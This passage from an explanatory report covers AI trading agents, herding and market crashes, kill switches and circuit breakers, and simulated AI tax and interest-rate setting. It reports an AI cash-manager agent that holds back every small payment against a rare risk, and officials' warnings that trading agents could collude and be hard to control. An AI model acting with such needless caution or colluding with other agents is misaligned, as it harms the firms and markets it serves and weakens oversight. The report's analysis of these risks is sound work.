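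The last row of the table shows a less expected result. The researchers told the model that its client was a long-term saver, a trend follower, a bargain hunter, a cautious retiree or a day trader. Although this mix sounds diversified, the trend followers sold when prices fell. Luna agents had been harmless with a single set of instructions, but with the five investor types, 400 of them turned the smaller sale into a crash in every run.

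The exact thresholds are uncertain because each agent's behaviour in a given condition is based on nine answers from the model. When the researchers resampled those answers, 300 DeepSeek agents caused a crash in anywhere from 40% to 100% of runs, and 800 Gemini agents in anywhere from 0% to 100%. The simulated stock is also thinly traded, since a $12 million sale over ten minutes moves its price by 2.6%. In a deeper market, the same crash would take more agents. Wang and Saxena mention that Robinhood reported over 150,000 accounts with AI agents in September 2026, so a few hundred agents would be a small fraction of that total. But those agents would have to hold the same small company's shares and react in the same way within minutes.

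### What happens to the herd-follower

In *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (2026), Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues studied herding from the trader's side. They trained programs on hourly prices of three cryptocurrencies from March 2024 to February 2026. One type of program got a bonus for following the recent price trend, as a small investor afraid of missing out might. Another got a bonus for trading often, as a rough stand-in for a manipulator, and a third aimed for steady profits. The trend followers had the most frequent spells of hourly losses above 2%, but these were short. The programs rewarded for trading often had the fewest spells, but theirs lasted longest.

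These are losses to the strategy, not market crashes. The programs learned separately and their trades did not affect the price, so the study cannot show what happens when many of them sell at once. The herding also came from the bonus rather than from similarity between models. Aldridge and colleagues treat the results as a pilot, based on one training run for each setting and visual inspection of charts.

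Their price data show why AI herding is hard to identify in real markets. Hourly returns on the three coins had correlations of 0.64 to 0.73, and all three had their worst hour at the same time on 10 October 2025, during the wave of liquidations described earlier. Prices in this market normally fall together, so such movement is not evidence that AI traders caused it.

### Why the results differ

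Ross and colleagues report the most hopeful result and Wang and Saxena the most alarming one, but their markets use different price rules. In Ross and colleagues' market, the price change depends on net purchases divided by the number of traders. A thousand traders who each sell ten shares move the price as far as ten traders doing the same, so a crowd can never overwhelm the buyers. In Wang and Saxena's market, every share sold pushes the price down, and value traders can buy only a limited number per second. Ross and colleagues' market can therefore show whether the crowd is right about the value, but not whether it is too big for the market. Their model includes a setting for market depth, but they do not compare deep markets with thin ones.

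The agents in the two markets also had different information. In the first market, each agent received an estimate of the share's true value in every round. An agent that believes the share is worth $100 buys when the price falls to $95. The agents in the sell-off saw recent prices and their own gains or losses, but nothing about value, so a falling price gave them a reason only to sell or wait. This probably explains more of the difference in results than the choice of models does. A real AI agent would have some information about value, but during a sudden fall it may not know whether that information is out of date.

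Having several models in the market helps only if they would act differently in the situation that arises. In the sell-off, mixing three models reduced the deepest fall from 17.3% to 12.8%, close to the 13.8% that 200 DeepSeek agents caused alone. The mixture mainly replaced some sellers with Luna agents that did nothing. Ross and colleagues point out that mixing models removes similarities that come from a shared design, but not those that come from a shared situation. For example, traders who start with the same amount of money run out of cash at about the same time whichever model they use. In the fund game, even identical copies of one model disagreed. The number of suppliers is therefore a poor measure of herding risk.

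Disagreement is useful in a market because somebody has to buy what the others sell. In a fund there is no buyer, and investors who redeem lower the payoff of those who stay. If ten investors redeem at s = 0.7, the other 40 get about $1.31 each instead of $1.40. They still do better than those who left, but the fund has lost money it would have kept if everyone had stayed.

### What central banks are doing about it

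The Bank of England is running its own simulations. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the testing would focus on herding, according to a letter to Parliament from Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability. The letter, published in April, answered a complaint by the Treasury Committee, a group of MPs, that the Bank was waiting to see what happened.

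The BIS's *Project Logos* is a collaboration between the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and the BIS innovation centres in London and the euro area. It will put language models in charge of simulated investment portfolios and compare them with managers that follow fixed rules, to find out which conditions amplify or dampen correlated decisions. The project was still under way in June 2026 and had not reported any results.

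The market simulations don't compare AI agents with fixed rules. Ross and colleagues compare language models with traders who act at random, and Wang and Saxena compare a market with agents to one without them. But in real markets AI agents would replace people and programs that already herd, such as the portfolio insurers of 1987, so they would add to the danger only if they herded more. Hedge funds are a current example of herding. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* of November 2026, many of them follow similar strategies with borrowed money in several countries' government bonds, and their sales seem to have contributed to the rise in French bond yields.

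Officials have nonetheless become more worried. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, said in November that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity. In its report of 26 November, the Bank said that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control both individual AI agents and groups of them. It added that common technologies and providers are deepening the connections between financial firms.

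According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the committee reasons that agents responding to the same information could move deposits and investments faster. Banks and regulators would then have less time to react, even if every agent did what its owner intended. This is the danger in the fund game, where each investor pursued its own return. The committee wants safeguards to grow with the authority firms give to agents. For now it considers the use of AI agents in systemically important functions limited, which fits the October survey, in which only 2% of firms reported agents with broad autonomy.

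That judgement covers the parts of finance whose failure would damage the whole system. It applies less to small investors' agents and small companies' shares, where a few hundred agents could be enough to cause a crash if the sell-off simulation is roughly right. A crash in one small company's shares would hurt owners who sold at the bottom, but it would be unlikely to threaten a bank.

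## Can people or automatic brakes stop a market in time?

To stop a faulty trading program, a person has to notice the fault, find its source and use a control that works. The staff of Knight Capital, an American broker, took 45 minutes to do this on 1 August 2012, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Automatic brakes react much faster, but they stop sound trading as well as faulty trading, and there is some evidence that traders hurry to sell before a halt.

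### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying its findings, explains what went wrong. Knight's order router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges, needed new code for a New York Stock Exchange scheme that began on 1 August. In the days before, a technician missed one of the router's eight servers when copying the code, and nobody checked the work.

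The new code reused a software flag that had once activated an old function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it, so on the eighth server the flag still activated it. Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the code and did not retest the function. This broke the feedback loop, so the server kept sending orders however many shares it had already traded. It turned 212 small customer orders into over 4 million trades, an average of nearly 1,500 a second.

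The first warnings came at about 8:01 a.m., when an internal system at Knight began e-mailing a group of staff that "Power Peg" was disabled. It sent 97 of these messages before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

When trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account for trades that the firm's systems could not match to a customer's order. Because the account collected positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. Their monitoring screen did not display the account's limits, raised no alarms and fell behind when trading was heavy. Technicians tried to repair the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers then began to run Power Peg as well.

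When the orders stopped, Knight held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold short about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others. In 37 companies, the share price had moved by more than 10% and Knight had accounted for more than half of all trading.

Knight's staff were watching from the first minutes, but that alone did not stop the router. The account had a $2 million limit, but no program enforced it. If the account's positions grew at a steady pace, they passed that limit in less than a second. Knight knew how to build an automatic cut-off, because one of its trading groups had one for certain strategies. The firm had no clear instructions on when technicians should disconnect a faulty system, so they looked for the cause first. It later paid $12 million to settle the case, according to the SEC (2013).

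### Where each brake acts

| Brake | What it stops | What sets it off |
|---|---|---|
| Order check | One order, before it reaches the exchange | Size, price, duplication or a firm's capital limit |
| Kill switch | One program or one firm | A person, or a limit on losses or positions |
| Price band | Trading in one share | A price too far from its recent average |
| Market-wide circuit breaker | Trading in all shares and share options | A fall in the whole index |
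| Interval auction | Continuous trading | The clock |

An order check acts earlier than any other brake and covers the least. Knight had one that rejected prices more than 9.5% away from the market, but it did not apply to orders received before the opening, and the fault was in the quantity, not the price. Comparing the orders that left the router with those that entered it would have exposed the problem at once. But order checks cannot detect many traders acting together. If 300 AI agents each sell 300 shares in the same few minutes, every order is small and correctly priced.

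A kill switch cancels a program's waiting orders and blocks new ones. It does nothing about positions that the program has already built up.

American exchanges introduced price bands for individual companies' shares after the 2010 crash. For large companies, the band usually extends 5% above and below the average price of the previous five minutes, and no trade may take place outside it. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes.

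Falls in the S&P 500 trigger the market-wide circuit breaker. If the index falls 7% below the previous day's close, trading stops for 15 minutes, and a 13% fall stops it for another 15. Each of these halts can happen only once a day and only before 3:25 p.m. A 20% fall closes the market for the rest of the day.

Interval auctions would change trading at all times, not only in emergencies. Exchanges normally process orders one by one as they arrive. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, proposed collecting orders and matching them at a single price at regular intervals, for example every tenth of a second. Suppose a market maker is offering to buy a share at $10.00 when the index future drops, which makes the share worth $9.90. Five equally fast traders try to sell at the old price while the market maker tries to cancel. If the exchange takes the first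 message to arrive, the market maker loses 10 cents a share five times out of six, and has to recover the loss by quoting worse prices to everyone. In an auction, the market maker has until the end of the interval to cancel. If it still cancels too late, the five sellers have to underbid one another, which brings the price down to about $9.90.

The proposal targets the race for speed and would do little to stop a crash. A four-minute fall would spread over 2,400 such auctions, and no human could intervene between them. The auction that reopens a market after a halt uses the same method but collects orders for minutes, which gives people time to decide whether to buy.

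### Hundreds of halts on one morning

Price bands had their hardest test on Monday 24 August 2015. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) reports that SPY, the fund that tracks the S&P 500, fell more than 5% before the 9:30 opening, and that E-mini futures dropped to the lowest price their exchange allowed. Trading in individual securities was halted 1,278 times that day, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Of these halts, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products (mostly funds whose shares trade like a company's), an average of about three each. The other 80% of such products had no halts. The whole market never fell far enough to set off the market-wide breaker.

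Normally a fund's price stays close to the value of its holdings because traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. That morning nearly half of the underlying shares did not start trading on time on the New York Stock Exchange, partly because of the exchange's own safeguards. Traders therefore could not tell what the funds were worth, and could not easily offset the risk of buying them. The delays are not the full explanation, because a large fund that tracks Nasdaq shares also swung sharply although all the shares it holds had opened on time.

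*The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, an analysis by Gerig and Murphy that the SEC published, found that the halts came from a surge in trading combined with a withdrawal of liquidity. Funds that usually moved closely with the S&P 500 were more likely to be halted. Other SEC economists found that the gap between buying and selling prices in funds was seven times its average over the next five trading days, and that it was wider in funds with more halts. The halts may have widened the gap by discouraging market makers, or the same panic may have caused both.

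The ICI, which represents the fund industry and so has an interest in the question, blamed the trading rules rather than the design of the funds. The heads of two exchange groups agreed. A broader study by SEC economists compared the price bands with the simpler single-share halts they replaced, and found no fall in the number of trades that exchanges had to cancel as clearly erroneous.

### China repeats an American mistake

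China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 1 January 2016 and withdrew it a week later. A 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. Shine's *Circuit breaker may have exacerbated markets plunge* reports that on 4 January, the first trading day, the first halt began at 1:12 p.m. and the market closed at 1:33. Bloomberg's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets* (2016) describes investors rushing to sell when trading resumed because they feared being locked in. Volume rose to its highest level of the day.

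On Thursday the same thing happened within half an hour of the opening. By then Shanghai shares had lost 12% and Shenzhen shares 15% since the end of December, according to BOFIT (2016), a research institute of the Bank of Finland. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening. Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) quotes the regulator's spokesman as saying the breaker had not been the main cause of the fall, but its "negative effect" had "outweighed its positive effect". Analysts said the two triggers were too low and too close together.

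The United States had already made the same mistake. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) describes how the exchanges set up their first breakers in 1988, after the 1987 crash. The triggers were falls of 250 and 400 points in the Dow, about 12% and 19% at the time. As share prices rose, the same number of points became a smaller percentage. The exchanges raised the triggers to 350 and 550 points in early 1997, but on 27 October of that year the 350-point trigger halted trading after a fall of only 4.54%. Trading resumed at 3:06 p.m., the Dow dropped another 200 points in 24 minutes, and the 550-point trigger closed the market for the day.

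The exchanges responded by switching to percentages and setting them much higher, at 10%, 20% and 30%. In 2010 the Dow fell about 9% without triggering a halt, and two years later the exchanges adopted the present 7%, 13% and 20%. A fixed trigger therefore has the same weakness as any other fixed rule in a changing market, and regulators raised this one after one bad experience and lowered it after the next.

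### March 2020

The present triggers went unused until the Covid-19 pandemic, when the index reached the 7% trigger four times in eight trading days.

| Date | Time of halt | Lowest point that day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

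All of the more than 9,000 securities stopped trading in time, and all S&P 500 shares had reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The only manual step was in the futures market, where the Chicago Mercantile Exchange did not receive the automatic signal. Its staff stopped trading by hand when they heard the announcement on a conference call. Although they were already on the line and expecting a halt, they took about a minute each time, and some 4,400 contracts traded in the meantime.

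The working group concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without doing harm. Quotes became steadier after each reopening, and the index never reached the 13% trigger. The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade association, also found that prices stabilised and selling pressure eased. But exchanges and large trading firms were judging their own rule, and they had only four cases and no comparable market without halts. Volatility usually subsides after a peak even without a halt. On 16 March the halt came one second after the opening, before most S&P 500 shares had traded on their main exchange, so it delayed a reaction to weekend news more than it interrupted a spiral.

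### Do traders rush to sell before a halt?

Economists call the rush towards a trigger the magnet effect. The clearest theory of it is in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024), which compares the same model market with and without a breaker. In the model, optimistic investors borrow to buy shares from pessimistic ones. The optimists cannot sell during a halt if the news gets worse, so they reduce their borrowing beforehand, and the price falls towards what the pessimists are willing to pay.

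The trader described earlier, who holds $500 of shares at a leverage of five, can survive a fall of up to 20%. If the trader fears a 25% fall before the next chance to sell, they have to cut leverage to four by selling $100 of shares now. How large a fall traders fear depends on how long the halt will last. Few expect a 25% fall in 15 minutes, but many might expect one overnight if the market closes in the middle of a panic. This could explain why the rush to sell in China came before the market reached the trigger that would close it for the day.

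In the model, volatility and trading rise steeply as the price nears the trigger. Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) add in a draft that a breaker makes the price more likely to reach the trigger. The economists tested the theory on E-mini trading from 2013 to 2020, using a measure of how far the market was from the next halt, and the data fitted the predictions. The breaker's effect is hard to separate from that of the fall itself, though, because a market close to a 7% loss is almost always in the middle of a violent sell-off.

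Other studies find no magnet effect. *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* (Clapham, 2018) examined 3,271 short interruptions on two European exchanges and found that trading slowed and volatility fell as the trigger approached. The World Federation of Exchanges reports that in March 2020 traders tended to hold back just before the halts. But the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy had the impression that price falls on the same days sped up towards the threshold.

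The American working group rejected the magnet effect for the 7% and 13% triggers, mainly because prices settled at levels unrelated to either. That is weak evidence, because the theory concerns the minutes before a halt, not where prices settle later. The group drew no conclusion about the 20% trigger, which has never been reached. That trigger is also the only one that closes the market for the day, so the rush to sell should be strongest there if the theory is right.

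*Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the 2016 halts failed to stabilise prices and delayed their adjustment to news. Together, the studies suggest that brief halts with widely spaced triggers do little harm, but that a trigger that locks investors in is risky if they can anticipate it.

### Breeden's question

AI agents make this problem harder because they act quickly and in large numbers. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor, discussed them in *Agents of change*, a speech at the European Central Bank's annual forum in Sintra, Portugal, on 30 June 2026. Breeden (2026) said that the existing rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that relying on a human in the loop for every action was unlikely to be realistic. Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, called this a shift, as the Bank had insisted for years that its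 existing frameworks were sufficient.

Seers also listed market-wide kill switches among the measures under consideration. Breeden's speech was more tentative. She said the Bank's simulations of AI investors could help explore whether markets need a safeguard, similar to a circuit breaker or a kill switch, that could restrict or halt all trading if faulty AI models set off a crash. She did not propose a design or say who would operate it.

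Banks, technology companies and academics had raised practical objections in February, at a meeting of a consortium run by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. The Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) report that members thought AI agents might act too fast for existing kill switches and circuit breakers. Some worried that shutting down a system could also block payments across the financial system. Others asked whether AI trading posed new risks compared with older algorithms. The minutes also record that in June a member suggested kill switches for consumers' agents, which might move many customers' money at once.

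### Who would pull the switch, and on what signal?

The present market-wide breaker requires no judgement, because a computer compares an index with a number, but a switch for faulty AI models would require somebody to decide that AI models were at fault. Knight's own engineers could not identify their faulty program within 45 minutes, and the American agencies that investigated the 2014 Treasury spike never found what had set it off. Identifying a faulty model would be harder still for a regulator, who would be watching orders from hundreds of firms, usually without knowing what kind of program sent them.

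A firm can identify its own programs, so it is well placed to shut them off, but it has little reason to do so if they are making money in a crash. Bank Underground's *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on a blog for Bank of England staff, suggests that withdrawing an agent's access to payment services such as Visa or SWIFT could also act as a kill switch. This might work for agents that shop or pay bills, but it would be slow in a market crash because an agent with money already in its brokerage account can keep trading without making a payment.

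Automatic signals need no judgement but produce false alarms. A US trading year has about 98,000 minutes, so a detector that checks the market once a minute and is wrong once in 10,000 checks would halt trading needlessly about ten times a year. A large price fall is a much rarer signal. The S&P 500 fell 7% below the previous close on only 16 days between 1962 and early 2021, but a halt triggered by such a fall comes after much of the damage is done.

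A better signal might give earlier warning. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, a theoretical paper, shows that triggering a halt at a set level of volatility instead of a set price weakens the magnet effect, but this is untested in a real market. For a single firm, the best signals are simpler and closer to the fault, such as a program sending out more orders than it receives.

### Open positions and markets that never close

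Stopping a program leaves its owner with whatever the program has already bought or sold. Knight's loss came from $6.65 billion of positions that remained after the orders had stopped. A switch that also sold the positions would be a new source of forced selling, at the worst moment. A switch that stopped only half of a hedged trade, such as a program that sells futures to offset the shares a bank owns, would increase the bank's risk.

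Switching off every AI agent at once would also remove the agents that were buying. In Wang and Saxena's simulated sell-off, halving the number of value traders doubled the fall even without any AI agents. A more selective switch could let agents reduce their positions but not enlarge them. This would still leave fewer buyers in a falling market, because an agent with no position could not buy.

The American market-wide breaker operates only during the stock exchange's regular hours, from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. In March 2020, index futures had a separate overnight limit of 5% below the previous close, which they reached before three of that month's four halts. If the news justified a 9% fall, sellers found no buyers at the lowest permitted price, and the rest of the fall had to wait until the stock market opened. The futures exchange has since widened the limit to 7%, and after a daytime halt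 it now reopens futures five minutes before shares, so that share traders have a price to go by. *Market-wide circuit breakers*, a proposal by the large trading firm Optiver, would replace the overnight limit with a halt followed by a reopening, and measure daytime falls from the opening auction instead of the previous close.

A market that never closes has no previous closing price from which a circuit breaker can measure a fall. A breaker could compare the price with its level an hour or a day earlier, but if the price fell 1% an hour for seven hours, a 7% trigger would go off only if it used the daily comparison. Currencies and cryptocurrencies also trade on many platforms, and a halt on one may leave the others without a reliable price. The halt in Chicago futures trading may have worsened the 2016 sterling crash for this reason. The worst minutes of the crypto liquidations on Hyperliquid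 in October 2025 began at 5:16 p.m. New York time on a Friday, more than an hour after the stock exchange and its circuit breakers had shut down for the weekend.

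## Could governments and central banks hand decisions to such systems?

Governments and central banks already leave some decisions to fixed rules, much as exchanges leave market-wide halts to a computer. Income tax and unemployment benefits adjust to the economy without a vote, and some central bank lending is open to any qualifying bank that asks. Economists have tested learning algorithms and AI agents on taxes, interest rates and bank payments, but only in simulated economies or invented scenarios.

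### Rules that already run by themselves

Suppose a country taxes income above $10,000 at 30%. A worker who earns $40,000 pays $9,000. If a recession cuts her pay to $30,000, she pays $6,000, so her income after tax falls by $7,000 instead of $10,000. Economists call such taxes, along with unemployment benefits, automatic stabilisers, because they support spending when the economy shrinks and restrain it during a boom. Legislators choose the rates in advance, so the stabilisers take effect in a recession without a new decision.

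Many central banks also run a standing facility, which lends overnight at a published rate to any eligible bank that offers collateral. If that rate is 4.25%, a bank with spare collateral has little reason to pay another bank 5%, so the facility acts as a ceiling on overnight rates. However, a committee sets the main interest rate.

Economists have long argued about whether such committees should follow a formula. In 1993 the American economist John Taylor showed that a simple one described the Federal Reserve's recent decisions quite well:

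interest rate = 2 + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × output gap

The output gap is the percentage by which the economy produces more than it can sustain. With 4% inflation and a gap of 1%, the formula gives an interest rate of 7.5%. Each extra point of inflation raises the rate by 1.5 points. If the rate rose by less than inflation, borrowing would become cheaper in real terms, people would spend more, and inflation would climb further.

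If a formula set interest rates, businesses could predict them more easily, and a government could not get them lowered before an election by pressuring the central bank. But a formula accounts only for what its designers anticipated. No formula based on inflation and output would have produced the Federal Reserve's promise of support after the stock market crash of October 1987. The Federal Reserve publishes the rates that several such formulas prescribe, but its policymakers make the decision.

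### When people respond to the policy

A program that sets policy from past data can also fail because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. Suppose the data show 6% unemployment when inflation is 2%, and half a point less unemployment for each extra point of inflation. A program that aims for 4% unemployment would choose 6% inflation. This works while workers still expect 2%, because wages lag behind prices, which makes hiring cheaper. Once workers expect 6%, they demand matching pay rises and unemployment returns to 6%. To get back to 4%, the program has to raise inflation to 10%, and then to 14% once workers expect 10%.

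In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas argued that patterns in past data depend on the policy of the time, so they cannot show what would happen under a different one. This became known as the Lucas critique. A year earlier Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, had observed that a statistical pattern tends to collapse once officials use it for control. His observation, now called Goodhart's law, also covers people who manipulate the measure itself. Re-estimating the pattern more often helps only partly, because new data arrive after people have adapted.

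### Project Cybersyn

Chile's socialist government tried to use up-to-date data to manage the economy between 1971 and 1973. The British management theorist Stafford Beer and a Chilean team designed Project Cybersyn, which linked state-run factories to a computer in Santiago by telex. Factories reported figures such as output, stocks of raw materials and absences. The software flagged unusual values, first to the factory's managers and then, if the problem persisted, to officials above them.

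Cybersyn measured production but never controlled it or set prices, wages or quotas. Its best-known use came in October 1972, when officials coordinated supplies over the telex network during a strike by lorry owners. The team also built a prototype control room and worked on a simulator of the economy, but neither was in regular use when the military coup of September 1973 ended the project.

### Taxes learned in a simulated economy

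Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022), in *The AI Economist*, tried to get around the Lucas critique by letting the taxpayers learn as well. In their simulation, four or ten workers gather materials, trade them and build houses, and the more skilled ones earn more from the same work. At the start of each tax year, a planner sets the tax rate for each income bracket, and the revenue is shared equally among the workers. A run lasts ten tax years of 100 steps each. The workers and the planner are neural networks that learn by trial and error. The workers are rewarded for after-tax income and penalized for effort, while the planner is rewarded for a social goal, such as equality multiplied by productivity.

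Each new tax changes the workers' best choices, and their response changes the planner's best tax. Early in training, the planner's results swung widely. The researchers reduced the swings by starting without taxes, raising them gradually, and keeping some randomness in the programs' choices.

In a one-step economy, the planner found the schedule that the economist Emmanuel Saez had shown to be optimal, which is a useful check on the method. In one four-worker layout of the larger world, it beat Saez's formula by 12% on the balance between equality and productivity, and by 8% on a measure of average well-being that gives more weight to low earners.

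The workers learned to reduce their tax by earning more in some periods and less in others. Suppose a schedule takes 50% of the first $100 and 10% of anything above it. A worker who earns $100 in each of two years pays $100 in total, but one who earns nothing in the first year and $200 in the second pays $60. The planner still did better than Saez's formula.

Zheng and colleagues say that their method does not suffer from the Lucas critique, because its simulated workers adapt to every policy. That is true inside the simulation, but real taxpayers may adapt differently, since they can retire, emigrate or hide income and the simulated workers cannot. The researchers say that their conclusions are not meant for the real world. In a related paper, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), the team called its work a proof of concept and declined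 to endorse the learned policies for policymaking.

Later projects use language models instead. In *LLM Economist* (2025), each simulated worker has an invented biography, and a planner starts from the US federal brackets and proposes new rates after the workers have had a "tax year" to adapt. *TaxAgent* (2025) found that its planner increased equality without a substantial loss of productivity, again in a simulation. Such workers may be more lifelike, but a language model could describe a taxpayer convincingly and still misjudge how much less people would work at a higher rate.

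### Interest rates learned from American data

The best-known experiment on interest rates is in *Optimal monetary policy using reinforcement learning* (Hinterlang and Tänzer, 2021), a discussion paper from the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank. Hinterlang and Tänzer first used 80 quarters of American data, from 1987 to 2007, to estimate how inflation and the output gap respond to interest rates. They built a linear model and a neural network, and the neural network fitted the data 35% better. A learning algorithm then set interest rates in this estimated economy, with a penalty whenever inflation or output missed its target.

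Finally, they replayed the 20 years with the learned rules. In the neural-network economy, linear rules reduced the central bank's loss by over 35%, and nonlinear ones by over 43%. All the learned rules beat both the common formulas and the rates that the Federal Reserve had set. If the loss is measured in squared misses, as is usual, a 43% reduction means the typical miss is about a quarter smaller.

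The comparison favours the program because it was trained and tested in the same estimated economy, while the Federal Reserve had no such practice. The data also end just before the financial crisis of 2008, and the Federal Reserve's rate never fell below 1% in those years, so the program could learn little about crises or rates near zero.

Hinterlang and Tänzer assume that the economy would have responded in the same way under a different rule, and they acknowledge that this assumption is open to the Lucas critique. To address this, they tested their linear rules in 11 other models in which households and firms anticipate policy. The linear rules generally kept inflation and output steadier than the common formulas did. The nonlinear rules, which produced the largest improvement, were not tested this way, so that result is less well supported.

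The work since then has stayed in simulation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Khundadze and Semmler that extended the approach to inflation, output and debt in a model of northern and southern Europe. On average, their program matched or outperformed a conventional control method, and it performed better when a shock hit the two regions differently. Wang, Feinstein and Chen (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Monetary Policy Under Macroeconomic Uncertainty*, compared nine learning methods with the Taylor rule. Ordinary Q-learning, the simplest of them, scored best, with an average of −615 and a reported spread of about 310, so the ranking may not be reliable.

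### An AI agent as a bank's cash manager

Banks settle large payments with one another through systems that central banks usually run, such as Fedwire in the United States. Each payment settles individually, and the paying bank needs the money in its account at that moment. A bank can set aside more money in advance, which is costly, or delay payments until other banks have paid it.

Aldasoro, of the Bank for International Settlements, and Desai, of the Bank of Canada, put this choice to OpenAI's o3 model in *AI agents for cash management in payment systems* (2025). They described three situations in a few sentences each and asked each question ten times.

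| Situation | Usual answer | Runs with this answer |
|---|---|---|
| $10 available, two $1 payments waiting, an urgent $10 payment possible next | Delay both | 10 of 10 |
| $10 available, payments of $1 and $2 waiting, $2 likely to arrive, an urgent $10 payment possible next | Send only the $1 | 9 of 10 |
| How much to set aside before three periods of uncertain payments | $5 | 8 of 10 |

A rough calculation supports the third answer. Setting aside $5 cost 7.5 cents and covered everything if two very likely payments arrived. Setting aside nothing would probably have cost over 20 cents in delays and borrowing. The second answer was a poor compromise, and Aldasoro and Desai concede that it was not fully optimal. Sending even $1 leaves $9, too little for the urgent payment if the expected money does not arrive.

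In the first situation, the model delayed both payments in every run even when the chance of an urgent payment was only 0.5%. Aldasoro and Desai treat this as consistent caution. It could also mean that the probability had little effect on the model's choice, since few managers would hold back every small payment for something that happens once in 200 periods.

Such caution could also spread from bank to bank. If every bank delays its small payments, each receives less money and has more reason to delay the next one, until payments stop moving. The experiment had only one agent, so it could not show this. In a later summary, Aldasoro and Desai call for simulations with many agents before any system-wide use, and recommend starting with non-urgent payments under human supervision.

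### Automatic help in a crisis

Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, argue that authorities will need such systems because private AI could shorten a crisis from days to minutes. In their model, investors choose whether to leave or stay, and a crisis happens if the share who leave exceeds the financial system's resilience. Staying costs c and pays b if there is no crisis. A human who tries to leave succeeds with probability p, while AI always succeeds. If m is the share of AI investors, a run occurs whenever resilience is below:

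threshold = (c / b) × ((1 − m) × p + m)

If c / b = 0.5 and p = 0.6, the threshold is 0.3 with only human investors, 0.4 when half are AI, and 0.5 when all are AI. A financial system with a resilience of 0.35 would survive in the first case and fail in the other two, although the only difference is how quickly investors can get out. The formula shows the direction of the effect, but its size in a real market is unknown.

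Danielsson and Uthemann want authorities to build or buy their own AI and connect it directly to the systems of banks and other regulators. An authority could then query firms' systems about how they would respond to a planned intervention, combine the answers, and query them again. Project Logos, by contrast, only simulates investors. They also want central banks to commit in advance to lending that starts automatically when prices fall by a set amount. Without such a commitment, a trader might sell a bond at $92, hoping to buy it back at $80 after others panic. If everyone knows that the lending will stop the fall at about $90, the trader can expect to gain $2 instead of $12 and has much less reason to start the run.

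The proposal for automatic lending is stronger than the one for official AI. Danielsson and Uthemann themselves argue that AI is least reliable in a crisis, because each crisis is different and past data do not show how officials will react to the next one. This applies equally to an authority's own AI, whereas automatic lending needs only a price and a formula. Goodhart's law is also a problem for direct links between systems, because a firm's AI could learn which answers bring more generous support.

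Investors who know that a guaranteed rescue will stop prices falling past a certain point can borrow more beforehand, which makes the rescue more likely and more expensive. Central banks have traditionally preferred to decide case by case, partly to keep investors unsure of being rescued. An automatic facility would also put public money at risk without any official judging whether the borrowers deserved help.

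### What the public would lose

When a government automates a decision, the political choice is made when somebody writes the system's goal. Suppose one tax plan produces an output of 1,000 with an equality score of 0.5, and another produces an output of 850 with a score of 0.6. An automated planner that multiplies the two numbers would choose the second plan, which scores 510 against 500. Many voters would disagree, but if a legislature had chosen the plan, they could see who had voted for it. Similarly, a committee that raises interest rates can explain its reasons and answer legislators' questions, while the designers of a neural network can mostly only report how it behaved in tests.

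A fixed formula is more predictable than a committee, which matters to anyone taking out a 25-year mortgage. A program that keeps learning loses this advantage, and it also has to experiment. If it set a random interest rate one quarter in twenty, it would make about four random decisions in 20 years. Even then, at four decisions a year, it would need more than 200,000 years to get through the 850,000 periods that the pricing programs typically needed. It would therefore have to do nearly all its learning in a simulator, and the simulator's accuracy would limit how good its decisions could be.

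No published simulator is close to keeping up with a real economy. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (Han, Li and colleagues, August 2026) reports a search of papers published since 1950, which found 737 that simulate an economy of interacting agents and ranked them on six levels. Only two reached the top level, where a model repeatedly compares itself with new data and corrects the differences. One, from 2010, re-fitted simulated traders to successive stretches of Nasdaq data, and the other, from 2025, adjusted its model to experimental results. Neither took in new data while the simulation was running. The AI Economist is one level below, because its tax rules change inside the simulation but nothing from outside corrects them.

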